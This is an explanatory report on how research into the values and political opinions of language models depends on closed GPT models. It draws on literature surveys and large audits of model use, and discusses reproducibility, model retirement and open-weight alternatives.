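# Reliance on closed GPT models in research on AI values and opinions, and what it means for reproducibility and open-weight models

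## What is being measured, and what makes a model closed or open-weight?

A values and opinions evaluation tests which attitudes, political positions or moral judgements a language model's answers express. Researchers mostly take the questions from surveys written for people. They ask the model a poll question, for example about guns or religion, and compare its answer with those of human respondents. They are interested partly because they worry that a slant in the model may influence the people who now use it to draft texts and weigh decisions.

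Much of this research has examined OpenAI's GPT models. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 works and found that GPT-3.5 was the most often used model. OpenAI runs its main GPT models on its own servers, and outsiders can query them only while the company offers them, so researchers may not be able to check a published result a few years later.

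A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word, word fragment or character) that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on very large collections of text.

Ma and colleagues take their definitions of what the surveys are meant to measure from the social scientist Manfred Max Bergman. In 1998, Bergman treated "attitude" and "opinion" as synonyms and defined an attitude as the "cognitive construction and affective evaluation of an attitude object by an agent", meaning that someone forms a picture of a thing and judges it good or bad. He defined a value as a group's evaluation of a whole array of objects. Ma and colleagues add a working distinction between opinion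 polls, which capture a society's current attitudes and opinions, and values, which are the underlying ethical and cultural beliefs and usually change more slowly.

These definitions have to be stretched somewhat to apply to software. Ma and colleagues treat the survey topic as the object, the model's internal processes as the construction and evaluation, and the model as the agent. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) are more cautious. They refer to a model's "opinions" only for brevity, and hold that its answers reflect the people who helped make it. A survey cannot settle this disagreement because it collects only answers.

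### One question and two ways to read the answer

Ma and colleagues print a typical prompt, which begins with an instruction to read a multiple-choice question and select one option. The question is how much the respondent worries about becoming the victim of a terrorist attack, and the options are A ("Worry a little"), B ("Do not worry at all"), C ("Worry a lot") and D ("Refused"). The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the model continues from there.

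Santurkar and colleagues created OpinionQA by turning 1,498 questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel into prompts. They gave these prompts to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups.

One way to get a result is to let the model write an answer and then read the text. If the reply is "C. Worry a lot", a search for the letter is enough. If the reply is a paragraph about the statistical rarity of terrorism, someone has to decide which option, if any, it matches. Some researchers train a classifier for this, and others use a judge model, a second language model that classifies or scores the answers of the model under test. Chance also affects this method, because hosted models usually pick each token partly at random. The same prompt can return A now and C a minute later, so a single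 reply is only one sample.

Researchers can look at a model's token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. These are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities for "A", "B" and the other answer labels, left out the refusal option and rescaled the rest to sum to one. A single query then yields a distribution of answers, which researchers can compare with the distribution among human respondents. This method requires access to the probabilities, which a company that hosts a model may limit or withhold.

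The two readings can disagree. Ma and colleagues cite experiments on Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, small models from Meta and Google, in some of which the most likely first token differed from the written answer in more than half of cases. For example, a model may give "A" a higher probability than "B" or "C" when its most likely reply begins "As an AI" and declines to answer. The order of the options can also change the answers, so many studies shuffle them. Two teams can therefore ask the same model the same Pew question and publish different opinions for it.

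### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not released. Outsiders can use it only through the provider's service, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets a program send prompts to the hosted model and receive its answers. A current example is GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends to customers who still use GPT-5.

Outsiders who test a closed model are testing a service that contains a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include instructions the provider adds before the user's question, filters on the output or a web search. If the service refuses to answer a question about how much it worries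 about terrorism, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter the provider recently added, and an outsider cannot reliably tell which.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, store and run. Michaelov and colleagues also require the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to compute the complete probability distribution for any input. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may now keep a copy, but running it is harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T class", which means roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights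 alone would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary university workstation has. Many open-weight models are much smaller.

Downloadable weights don't directly show what text a model was trained on. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data and code. One example is Apertus, now at version 1.5. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site offers the data, code, weights and methods for models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built together. In the United States, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does similar work. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says a fully open release should include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved part-way through training. Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, which it released on 30 November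 2026, has five small models and includes their checkpoints.

Releases this complete are uncommon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. "Open" in a paper's title usually means open-weight.

Openness is a property of each model rather than its model family (a developer's line of related models, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen). For instance, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not GPT-3 or GPT-4.

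### Snapshots and retirement: the case of GPT-4o

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, so OpenAI also offers snapshots, which are single dated versions of a model. GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024, has had three in its main line: gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A program that requests only "gpt-4o" receives whichever version is the default at the time, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that the default can change with each release. When the answers of a model offered under the same name change over time as a result, this is usually called drift.

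Asking for a dated snapshot should prevent this, because OpenAI promises not to make "changes that impact the outputs" of one. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote the promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* and observe that nobody has yet shown how far it holds in practice.

OpenAI also retires snapshots. It calls a model active until it announces the model's retirement, and deprecated from then on, although the model still runs. Once shut down, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The API dates below come from the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retirements, and from its November version. The ChatGPT dates come from a notice by OpenAI (2026).

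| Form of GPT-4o | Retirement announced | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (API) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 (API) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

GPT-4o has no single shutdown date. Researchers who typed survey questions into ChatGPT by hand lost access to the model in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. As of December 2026, the August 2024 snapshot is deprecated but still available through the API, so researchers who used it can rerun their studies until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

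OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement after the January date. Switching may suit a business that wants its customer-service software to keep working, but researchers can't use a different model to check whether GPT-4o gave the answers in a published table. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for continued access after a shutdown, and refers them to its sales team.

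### Reproducing and replicating

Scientists disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean, though both refer to repeating a study. Angermeir and colleagues quote the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. A result is reproducible if "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", meaning the original code, data and other materials, with the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. A result is replicable if an independent group can obtain it with a different measuring system and artifacts that the group has developed "completely independently".

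Other fields define "reproduction" and "replication" in ways that contradict the ACM's definitions, and some authors see no point in distinguishing them. Angermeir and colleagues drop the distinction for their own experiments. Their attempts did not meet the ACM's conditions for reproduction because the commercial models might have changed since the original studies, a possibility in every study of a hosted model. The attempts were also not independent enough for replication, because the team had the original authors' materials.

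In this report, reproducing a study means repeating it with the same model and materials and getting the same result. Replicating it means testing the same claim again with a different model or newly made materials. Some sources use these terms differently. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, write that research on retired models can no longer be "replicated", where this report would say "reproduced". Someone could still replicate such research by putting the Pew questions to Apertus. Different answers from Apertus would not show that the original study was mistaken, since the two models may differ.

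### Why values are harder to measure twice

Drift and retirement can affect any study of a hosted model, whether it concerns opinions or arithmetic, but arithmetic questions have known correct answers. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge whether numbers were prime. Performance differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. The correct answers had not changed, so the difference had to come from the models, the services around them or the way the test scored their replies.

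Santurkar and colleagues write that a subjective question has no "correct" response, and that even a refusal conveys something. Suppose that a model chose "Worry a little" in 70 of 100 runs last year, and a model with the same name chooses it in 40 of 100 runs today. Neither figure is wrong or looks odd on its own. A researcher who kept last year's raw answers can see that something has changed, but a team that runs the survey only once cannot. A team that rebuilds the prompt from a short description in a published paper will not know whether the difference comes from the model or from the team's own wording, option order or method of reading the answers.

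Human survey data do not serve as an answer key. Santurkar and colleagues score a model by how closely its answers match those of a chosen population, but they stress that a closer match is not always desirable (a group may hold racist views) or possible for every group at once. If a model's answers move away from those of Republicans and towards those of Democrats, its Republican score falls and its Democratic score rises, but neither change counts as an error. Researchers could add factual questions to the survey to check whether the model has changed. These would catch some updates, but an update can alter a model's answers about abortion without affecting its arithmetic.

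## How many studies of model values use GPT models?

Two teams have counted how many studies use GPT models. In the larger count, which covers work from 2022 to mid-2024, at least 45 percent of the works tested a closed GPT model, and the true share is probably higher. The smaller count comes from a review of twelve studies that gave models a popular political quiz, all of which tested a closed GPT model. Both counts cover the period when ChatGPT was new, and comparable figures for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

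### The survey of 67 works

The larger count is in an appendix to the survey by Ma and colleagues. They searched for the words "attitude", "opinion", "value", "culture" and "moral" together with "LLMs" or "Language Models", mainly in preprints and the proceedings of computational linguistics conferences. They finished most of the search in June 2024 and added some works in September. They recorded which types of model each work tested, ignoring size, so a study of Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters counts once under Llama-2.

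| Model type | Access | Works that tested it | Share of 67 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 30 | 45% |
| GPT-3 | closed | 22 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 21 | 31% |
| Llama-2 | open-weight | 17 | 25% |
| Mistral | open-weight | 9 | 13% |
| "ChatGPT" | closed | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-2 | open-weight | 7 | 10% |

Ma and colleagues count 37 types of model, though their table has 39 rows. Fourteen types appear in one work each, including Qwen, DeepSeek and OLMo, Ai2's fully open model. Ma and colleagues conclude that many open models "remain underexplored" and call this a significant research gap. They argue that studying a wider range of models would give a fuller picture, because different models often give inconsistent answers on subjective tasks.

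The total number of works in the survey is slightly uncertain. Its list of works by topic has 69 entries, but its table of models has 67 columns, one of which repeats a work. Dividing by 69 instead of 66 would lower the GPT-3.5 share only slightly, from 45 to 43 percent. An earlier version of the survey covered 63 works, 27 of which used GPT-3.5, also 43 percent.

The three closed GPT rows cannot be added together, because a study that tests several versions counts once for each. For example, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it appears in two rows. The sum of the three rows is therefore 73, more than the number of works.

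It would be more useful to know how many works tested any closed GPT model, but the row totals only give a range. The number is at least 30, because 30 works tested GPT-3.5, and at most 66, because one work did not report its models. It is probably well above 30, since some works concern GPT-3 specifically, such as *Who is GPT-3?* by Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022).

The "ChatGPT" row is another reason to treat 45 percent as a minimum, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. If all nine works in that row tested GPT-3.5, and none is already counted in the GPT-3.5 row, the total for GPT-3.5 rises to 39 works, or 58 percent. Counting every model with "GPT" in its name, however, can overstate reliance on closed models, because GPT-2 is open-weight.

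The survey also covers topics other than values and opinions. Of the 69 entries in its topic list, 18 fall under "Others". Nine of those concern personas and personality, four concern theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think), and the rest deal with truthfulness, sentiment or a mixture of topics. The share of studies using GPT models could be somewhat higher or lower among the other 51 entries.

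The number of works that tested only closed models matters even more for reproducibility, because other researchers can still rerun the open-weight part of a mixed study after the closed model is shut down. Row totals don't show which studies were mixed and which were wholly closed, but the smaller review does, because Röttger and colleagues describe each study individually.

### The twelve Political Compass studies

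The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and have no neutral option. Their answers place them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

Röttger and colleagues searched Google Scholar and two archives of research papers for "political compass" combined with terms for language models. By 12 February 2024 they had 265 results, which came to 57 distinct articles. Twelve of these gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. The other five also tested at least one other model, and three of them included an open one.

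Two of those seven collected no new answers. A student thesis by Merel van den Broek and a report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, reused results from Rozado's earlier article *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*. That leaves ten separate sets of answers, five of them from GPT-3.5 alone. Ghafouri and colleagues added Microsoft's Bing AI, and España-Bonet added Google's Bard, both of which are also closed.

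The three studies with open models differ in how many models they tested. Feng and colleagues tested 14, and Rozado's 2024 study tested 24, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. Thapa and colleagues translated the quiz into Bangla and gave it to four models, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones.

Eight of the 12 articles did not report their generation parameters, the settings that control how a model picks its tokens. The main one is temperature. At zero, the model picks the most probable token each time, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. Röttger and colleagues judge that six of the eight very likely left the temperature at a default above zero and ran each prompt only once, so their published results would be partly due to chance.

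The articles are also often vague about which model they tested. Röttger and colleagues could identify it only as "ChatGPT" in four of the 12, and in four cases the researchers typed the questions into a chat window by hand. In this review, "GPT-3.5" is a loose label that covers ChatGPT, several versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003 and some older models, such as text-curie-001, that others would class as GPT-3.

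These studies got different results for what was nominally the same model. Most placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left, but its economic score, on an axis from -10 to 10, ranged from about -7 in the study by Hartmann and colleagues to about 0 in the study by Feng and colleagues. In Bangla, it scored on the authoritarian right. In España-Bonet's study, gpt-3.5-turbo declined to express any opinions.

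The methods also differed, so this can't all be put down to differences between versions. Ten of the 12 articles used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the four options, while the other two let it write freely and then classified the text. Only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts, for instance by rewording the propositions or shuffling their order.

The figure of 12 out of 12 covers only one quiz and a period of about 13 months, starting in January 2023. Meta did not release Llama 2 until July of that year, so the earliest studies had fewer capable open-weight chat models to choose from. The search terms may also have biased the sample toward GPT models, since they included "gpt" but not the name of any other model family. This bias is probably small, because the team also searched for "language model" and "LLM", which should catch most studies of other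 models.

Several of the 12 also set out to study ChatGPT in particular, as their titles show. GPT-3.5 was an obvious choice for studying the political slant of a new and very popular app. But it is a problem when later writers cite such a study as evidence about language models in general.

At least four of the 12 articles are also among the works that Ma and colleagues surveyed, so the two counts do not independently confirm each other. The larger survey may understate the use of GPT models. Three of the 12 articles appeared in *Social Sciences*, *Public Choice* and *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, and all three tested only GPT-3.5. Ma and colleagues searched mainly in computational linguistics, so they may have missed similar articles elsewhere, though three cases are weak evidence.

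### GPT models as research tools

Both counts cover only the models under test, but researchers also use GPT models to process the answers. Rozado's 2024 study tested 24 models, some of them open, but used gpt-3.5-turbo to decide which option each reply expressed. Röttger and colleagues used a GPT-4 snapshot to decide whether free-text answers agreed or disagreed with a proposition. They checked the model's decisions against human labels and found them almost perfectly accurate.

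GPT models can also help write the questions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had GPT-4 reword 89 political statements and write a politically opposite version of each. Because they were also testing GPT-4, they repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model, and found negligible differences.

So a study that tests only open models can still depend on a closed model to score their answers. Once that judge model is shut down, other researchers could still collect the open models' answers again, but they could not repeat the original scoring. They would have to use another model or people as judges and check that the new labels agree with the original ones. Neither review reports how common this is.

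### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers say that research still relies on closed models, but they don't count the studies. Faulborn and colleagues write that "a large portion of the literature" on political bias investigates closed models, and cite five works. All five appear to be in the review by Röttger and colleagues, where they match the five studies that collected their own answers and tested only GPT-3.5. The citation therefore adds no new evidence about 2025.

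Lee (2026) similarly says in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* that most research using models as stand-ins for survey respondents relies on proprietary models. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues make a slightly different complaint in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, that the literature "still leans heavily on one-shot evaluations of single model versions". These researchers know the field, and their impressions deserve some weight. But a new paper usually has to point to a gap it fills, which is a reason to want a count as well.

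The reviews published since 2024 mostly address other questions, and the three described here give no figure to compare with the 45 percent. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines research on how well models reflect the demographic attributes and behaviour of real people. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Eck, 2025) sorts uses of language models in survey research by whether they come before, during or after data collection. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) groups studies of moral judgement largely by the theory or questionnaire they are based on, such as Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into a few basic types, including care and fairness.

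The choice of models now varies widely between studies. In *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025) gave a political test in 14 languages to ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed models. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek R1 and another open model with German political parties, using the questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool. Nine of the 11 models in the study by Faulborn and colleagues are open-weight, and Lee compared three open-weight model families with a panel of 2,058 people.

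The widest of these comparisons, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), tested 37 models as synthetic survey respondents. Ma and colleagues reported the same number of model types across their entire survey, though they counted different sizes of the same model as one. These examples show that by 2025 some researchers were studying political bias without testing any GPT model, but they can't establish a trend, because it would be just as easy to pick a few recent papers that tested only ChatGPT.

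Studies that compare many models also make the older kind of count less informative. A study of 37 models that includes one GPT model adds one to the GPT total, just as a study of ChatGPT alone does. The share of works that test a GPT model could therefore stay at 45 percent, or even rise, while the field becomes much less dependent on GPT models. An updated review would be more informative if it counted the studies that tested no open-weight model. Nine of the 12 Political Compass articles tested none.

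## Is other language-model research as concentrated, and what had changed by 2026?

In 2023, research on other topics also relied heavily on GPT models. By the first half of 2026, a GPT model still appeared in more than half of the scientific papers that used a language model, but roughly seven in ten of those papers used an open-weight model. The evidence comes from two large audits, one of all scientific fields and one of computational linguistics. Neither sorts papers by whether they study values and opinions.

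### Papers from all scientific fields

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of about 21 million scientific articles for the names of 98 model families and found possible matches in 339,787. Because a paper can name a model without using it, Dunivin trained three classifiers to filter the matches. One rejects words that only look like model names, such as "solar", which usually doesn't refer to the language model SOLAR. Another rejects passages that mention a model only as background. The last rejects disclosures that authors used AI to edit their text or search the literature. Without this filter GPT's share would look larger, because ChatGPT accounted for 72 percent of the matches it removed. The final set has 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

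On test passages, the classifiers were right 92 percent of the time about whether a word named a model, 89 percent about whether the study used that model, and 98 percent about disclosure statements. For model names and use, the answers were checked against labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed with human coders on 95 percent of 150 passages for names and 92 percent for use. A paper counts as using a model if even one passage is classified that way, so a paper that discusses GPT-4 at length without running it has many chances to be miscounted.

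Dunivin separates papers that use a single model family (40 percent) from those that use several (60 percent). Single-family papers mostly apply a model to a task, while multi-family papers more often compare models. The table shows what share of each group used each model family in the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Access | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
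| Qwen | mostly open-weight | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | open-weight | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | open-weight | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | open-weight | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT models accounted for 80.9 percent of single-family papers in 2023, so their share has nearly halved. Single-family papers have also become less common, falling from 55 to 36 percent of the total.

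Dunivin reports 16,125 papers that used one model family and 29,000 that used several. When the two groups are combined, about 57 percent of the papers used a GPT model and about 72 percent used an open-weight one. The remaining 28 percent used no open-weight model that Dunivin could identify, and this share matters most for reproducibility. Among the 12 Political Compass articles from 2023 and early 2024, the equivalent share was 75 percent.

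### Computational linguistics

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, which is closer to the literature that Ma and colleagues surveyed. The study focused mainly on the retirement of models, but it also recorded every model that each paper used. Of the papers that used closed models, 72 percent used at least one version that its provider had deprecated by June 2026.

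To do this, they gave the text of each paper to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and asked it to list the models the authors had run. They then checked 100 papers by hand and found that 94.6 percent of the 425 listed models were correct. This check could catch wrong entries but not necessarily missing ones. A second run with a Qwen model agreed with the first in 96.7 percent of cases, which suggests the results don't depend much on the choice of Gemma, although both models could have missed the same models in the papers.

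The yearly figures below cover the field's three main conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. "Closed" means a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The last column covers older models such as Google's BERT (2018), which researchers mostly use to classify text rather than generate it.

| Year | Papers | Open-weight | Closed | BERT-era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,430 | 23% | 33% | 82% |
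| 2024 | 3,139 | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| 2025 | 4,955 | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| 2026 (to June) | 2,650 | 88% | 65% | 31% |

The closed share in this table doubled between 2023 and 2026, while Dunivin found that GPT's share of single-family papers fell by almost half. Both can be true because the shares have different denominators. Dunivin counts only papers that use a large language model, whereas Dong and colleagues divide by all conference papers. Many papers in 2023 used only BERT or a similar model, so the closed and open-weight shares could both rise as the field took up large language models.

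In 2023, there were about 70 papers with an open-weight model for every 100 with a closed one. By 2026, there were about 135 for every 100. Open-weight models first appeared in more papers than closed ones in 2024 at the conferences, and in 2025 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a journal in the same field.

In 2026, 65 percent of the papers used closed models and 88 percent used open-weight ones, so at least 53 percent used both. At most 12 percent relied entirely on closed models, compared with at most 33 percent in 2023.

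Almost two thirds of the papers at these conferences still use a closed model, and that share barely changed between 2024 and 2026. But researchers now nearly always run an open-weight model as well.

### What the 95 percent figure means

Dong and colleagues report that OpenAI models appear in 95 percent of the papers that use a closed model, not of all papers. OpenAI models appear in 19,619 papers.

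| Group of papers | Number of papers | Share using an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | 20,575 | 95% |
| All papers since 2023 | 42,019 | about 46% |
| All papers since 2018 | 74,029 | 27% |

The middle figure is an estimate because the OpenAI total covers the whole period, though only about 500 of the closed-model papers date from before 2023. The bottom figure understates current use because it includes five years when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT.

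Of the papers that use closed models, 95 percent include one from OpenAI, 23 percent include one from Google, and 16 percent include one from Anthropic. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because many researchers test several companies' models side by side.

Dong and colleagues conclude that much of what the field knows about language models is really "knowledge about one provider's product". This seems fair for research on closed models but too strong for the whole field, since 22,883 papers in the archive use an open-weight model, more than use a closed one. Their worry that readers will treat findings about one company's models as general is still reasonable. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state their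 conclusions in terms of "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

Dunivin's results also depend on whether one counts papers or uses of model families. In 2026, multi-family papers used an average of 3.5 families. GPT appears in 65 percent of these papers but accounts for only about 18 percent of all family uses, almost the same share as Qwen. The 65 percent figure is the better guide to how many papers would be affected if OpenAI withdrew its models, while the 18 percent figure is the better guide to how much of the evidence comes from those models.

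In the same audit, open-weight models account for 44.0 percent of single-family papers in 2026, but only 35.8 percent (up from 12.8 percent in 2023) in a subset that Dunivin used to study authors' affiliations. The subset leaves out papers whose authors' countries are unknown, including about 60 percent of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen, so 44.0 percent is the better estimate of overall use.

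### Two smaller studies that seem to disagree

Two other studies, both covering the period up to 2024, give opposite impressions of which models researchers prefer.

*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models published from 2020 to 2024 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of these, 130 (85 percent) used or studied a closed GPT model. GPT-4 was the most common, with 61 papers, followed by GPT-3.5 with 41 and GPT-3 with 26.

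*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers submitted to eight machine-learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2024. It found that Llama was the most used model family, followed by GPT.

Researchers at CHI and at the machine-learning conferences use models for different purposes. In 96 of the 153 CHI papers, the model powered a system that the authors had built, such as a writing assistant, and only 15 papers studied the model itself. Someone building a prototype needs one model that works well, and can get it from an API without buying any hardware. At the machine-learning conferences, almost half of the papers propose a new algorithm, and about half concern training a model or adapting an existing one, and much of this work requires access to the weights.

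Of the CHI papers, 115 come from the 2024 conference, which had a submission deadline in autumn 2023. GPT's 85 percent share is close to the 81 percent that Dunivin found among 2023 papers that used only one model family. The CHI review is therefore good evidence about human-computer interaction research at that time, but its 85 percent is not a current figure.

How each team searched for papers could also have affected the results. Pang and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words that included "GPT", "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" but not "Llama" or "Mistral". They also searched for "language model" and "LLM", which should catch most papers the model names missed. When they read 200 of the papers their search had excluded, they found one that belonged in the review. At that rate they would have missed about 20 papers, and even if none of those used GPT, its share would still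 be about 75 percent. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on one missed paper, but only a much larger error would change the overall result.

Llama's first place is less certain. Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read the papers and choose from a list of models. The list had five OpenAI options, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, but only one for Llama. If the ranking treats those five as separate entries, Llama had an advantage. Their accuracy check covered hardware. GPT-4o mini found the number of graphics processors in 116 papers, while human readers found it in 172 of the same set.

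A third count from this period gives a result between the other two. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, sorted 6,198 preprints from all fields, up to June 2024, that named a specific model in the title or abstract. Of these, 48 percent named only closed models, 37 percent only open ones and 15 percent both. Abstracts rarely list every model in a study, so the share that used both was probably higher.

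These studies suggest that before 2025, reliance on GPT varied by type of research. People who built things with models mostly used GPT, while people who worked on the models themselves often used Llama. Values researchers have something in common with both groups, because they study the models themselves but usually need only the models' answers, which an API can supply.

### Concentration among open-weight models

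Research on open-weight models is also concentrated, though less so than research on closed models. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 66 percent of the papers with an open-weight model used one from Meta, which makes Llama. The next most common developers were Alibaba, which makes Qwen (38 percent), and Mistral AI (23 percent). By comparison, OpenAI's share of the papers with closed models was 95 percent.

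These totals combine every year up to 2026, so they don't show that Qwen has recently overtaken Llama. Dunivin found that Llama's share of multi-family papers fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026, while Qwen's rose to 62.1 percent. In single-family papers from 2026, Qwen makes up half of open-weight choices, and Chinese models as a group make up about 60 percent. Dunivin concludes that the growth of open-weight research reflects the success of particular models, especially Qwen, rather than a general turn towards openness.

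Such rapid turnover is common. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks 62 models across 108,514 papers that cite them. A model's use typically rises, peaks and declines. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. The analysis excludes models whose use was still rising, which could exaggerate how much sooner recent models peak. However, the trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models included.

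Trišović also found that a model's release year was a better predictor than its openness of how long researchers kept using it. Anyone can still run Llama 2, for example, but most researchers have moved on to other models. A model family's share of papers can hide this turnover. Papers counted as "GPT" in 2023 mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a 2026 paper counted in the same family may have used a quite different model.

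Most of the open-weight models in these papers are small. Dong and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44 percent of the mentions for which they could determine a size, and that the median size is 8 billion. Models with 7 billion parameters appear in 12,198 papers, compared with 4,605 for models with 70 billion, the most popular large size. Cost is a likely reason, since an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision and can run on one good graphics card.

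The largest open-weight models are used much less often. In the first half of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi family appeared in 0.1 percent of papers that used one model family and 4.8 percent of papers that used several. Those figures predate Kimi's three-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro, and Dunivin expects the family's share to grow.

The closed models that researchers test are often flagship products, so a study that compares open with closed models may in effect be comparing small models with large ones. If the two groups answer questions about abortion or immigration differently, the cause could be model size rather than whether the weights are public.

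Fully open models remain a minority. Dunivin's audit lists seven open-weight families individually, and none of them is fully open. Models such as OLMo and Apertus can therefore appear only under "other open-weight", a group used in 7 percent of single-family papers and 31 percent of multi-family papers in 2026. That group also includes many models with secret training data, so the shares for fully open models must be lower.

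### Research on values within these totals

These averages may not hold for research on values and opinions, because neither audit has a category for it. Dunivin sorts papers into broad fields, and a study of GPT-4's political views could fall under computer science (56 percent of single-family papers), social sciences (8 percent) or psychology (4 percent).

The choice of models also varies between fields. Dunivin built a statistical model to predict whether a single-family paper would use an open-weight model. Including each paper's subfield raised the prediction score from 0.67 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An average over all subfields could therefore differ greatly from the figure for any one of them.

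There is some evidence that early research on AI values relied on closed models more than other language-model research did. Three of the 12 Political Compass articles (25 percent) included an open-weight model. At the main computational linguistics conferences in 2023, between 41 and 70 percent of the papers that used a large language model included an open-weight one. The range depends on how many papers were in both the 33 percent and 23 percent groups. But 12 articles is a small sample. If the true rate were 41 percent, a sample of that size would still contain three or fewer articles with an open-weight model about a fifth of the time.

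The audits also don't record what each model was for. Dunivin counts a model as used whether researchers tested it, trained it or employed it as a tool, and Dong and colleagues don't examine the purpose of each model. This matters for research on values. Suppose one team surveys five open-weight models and uses GPT-4o to classify their replies, while another surveys GPT-4o and uses Llama to classify its replies. Each paper would count as using both closed and open-weight models. After GPT-4o shuts down, however, other researchers could still survey the first team's models again, but not the second team's.

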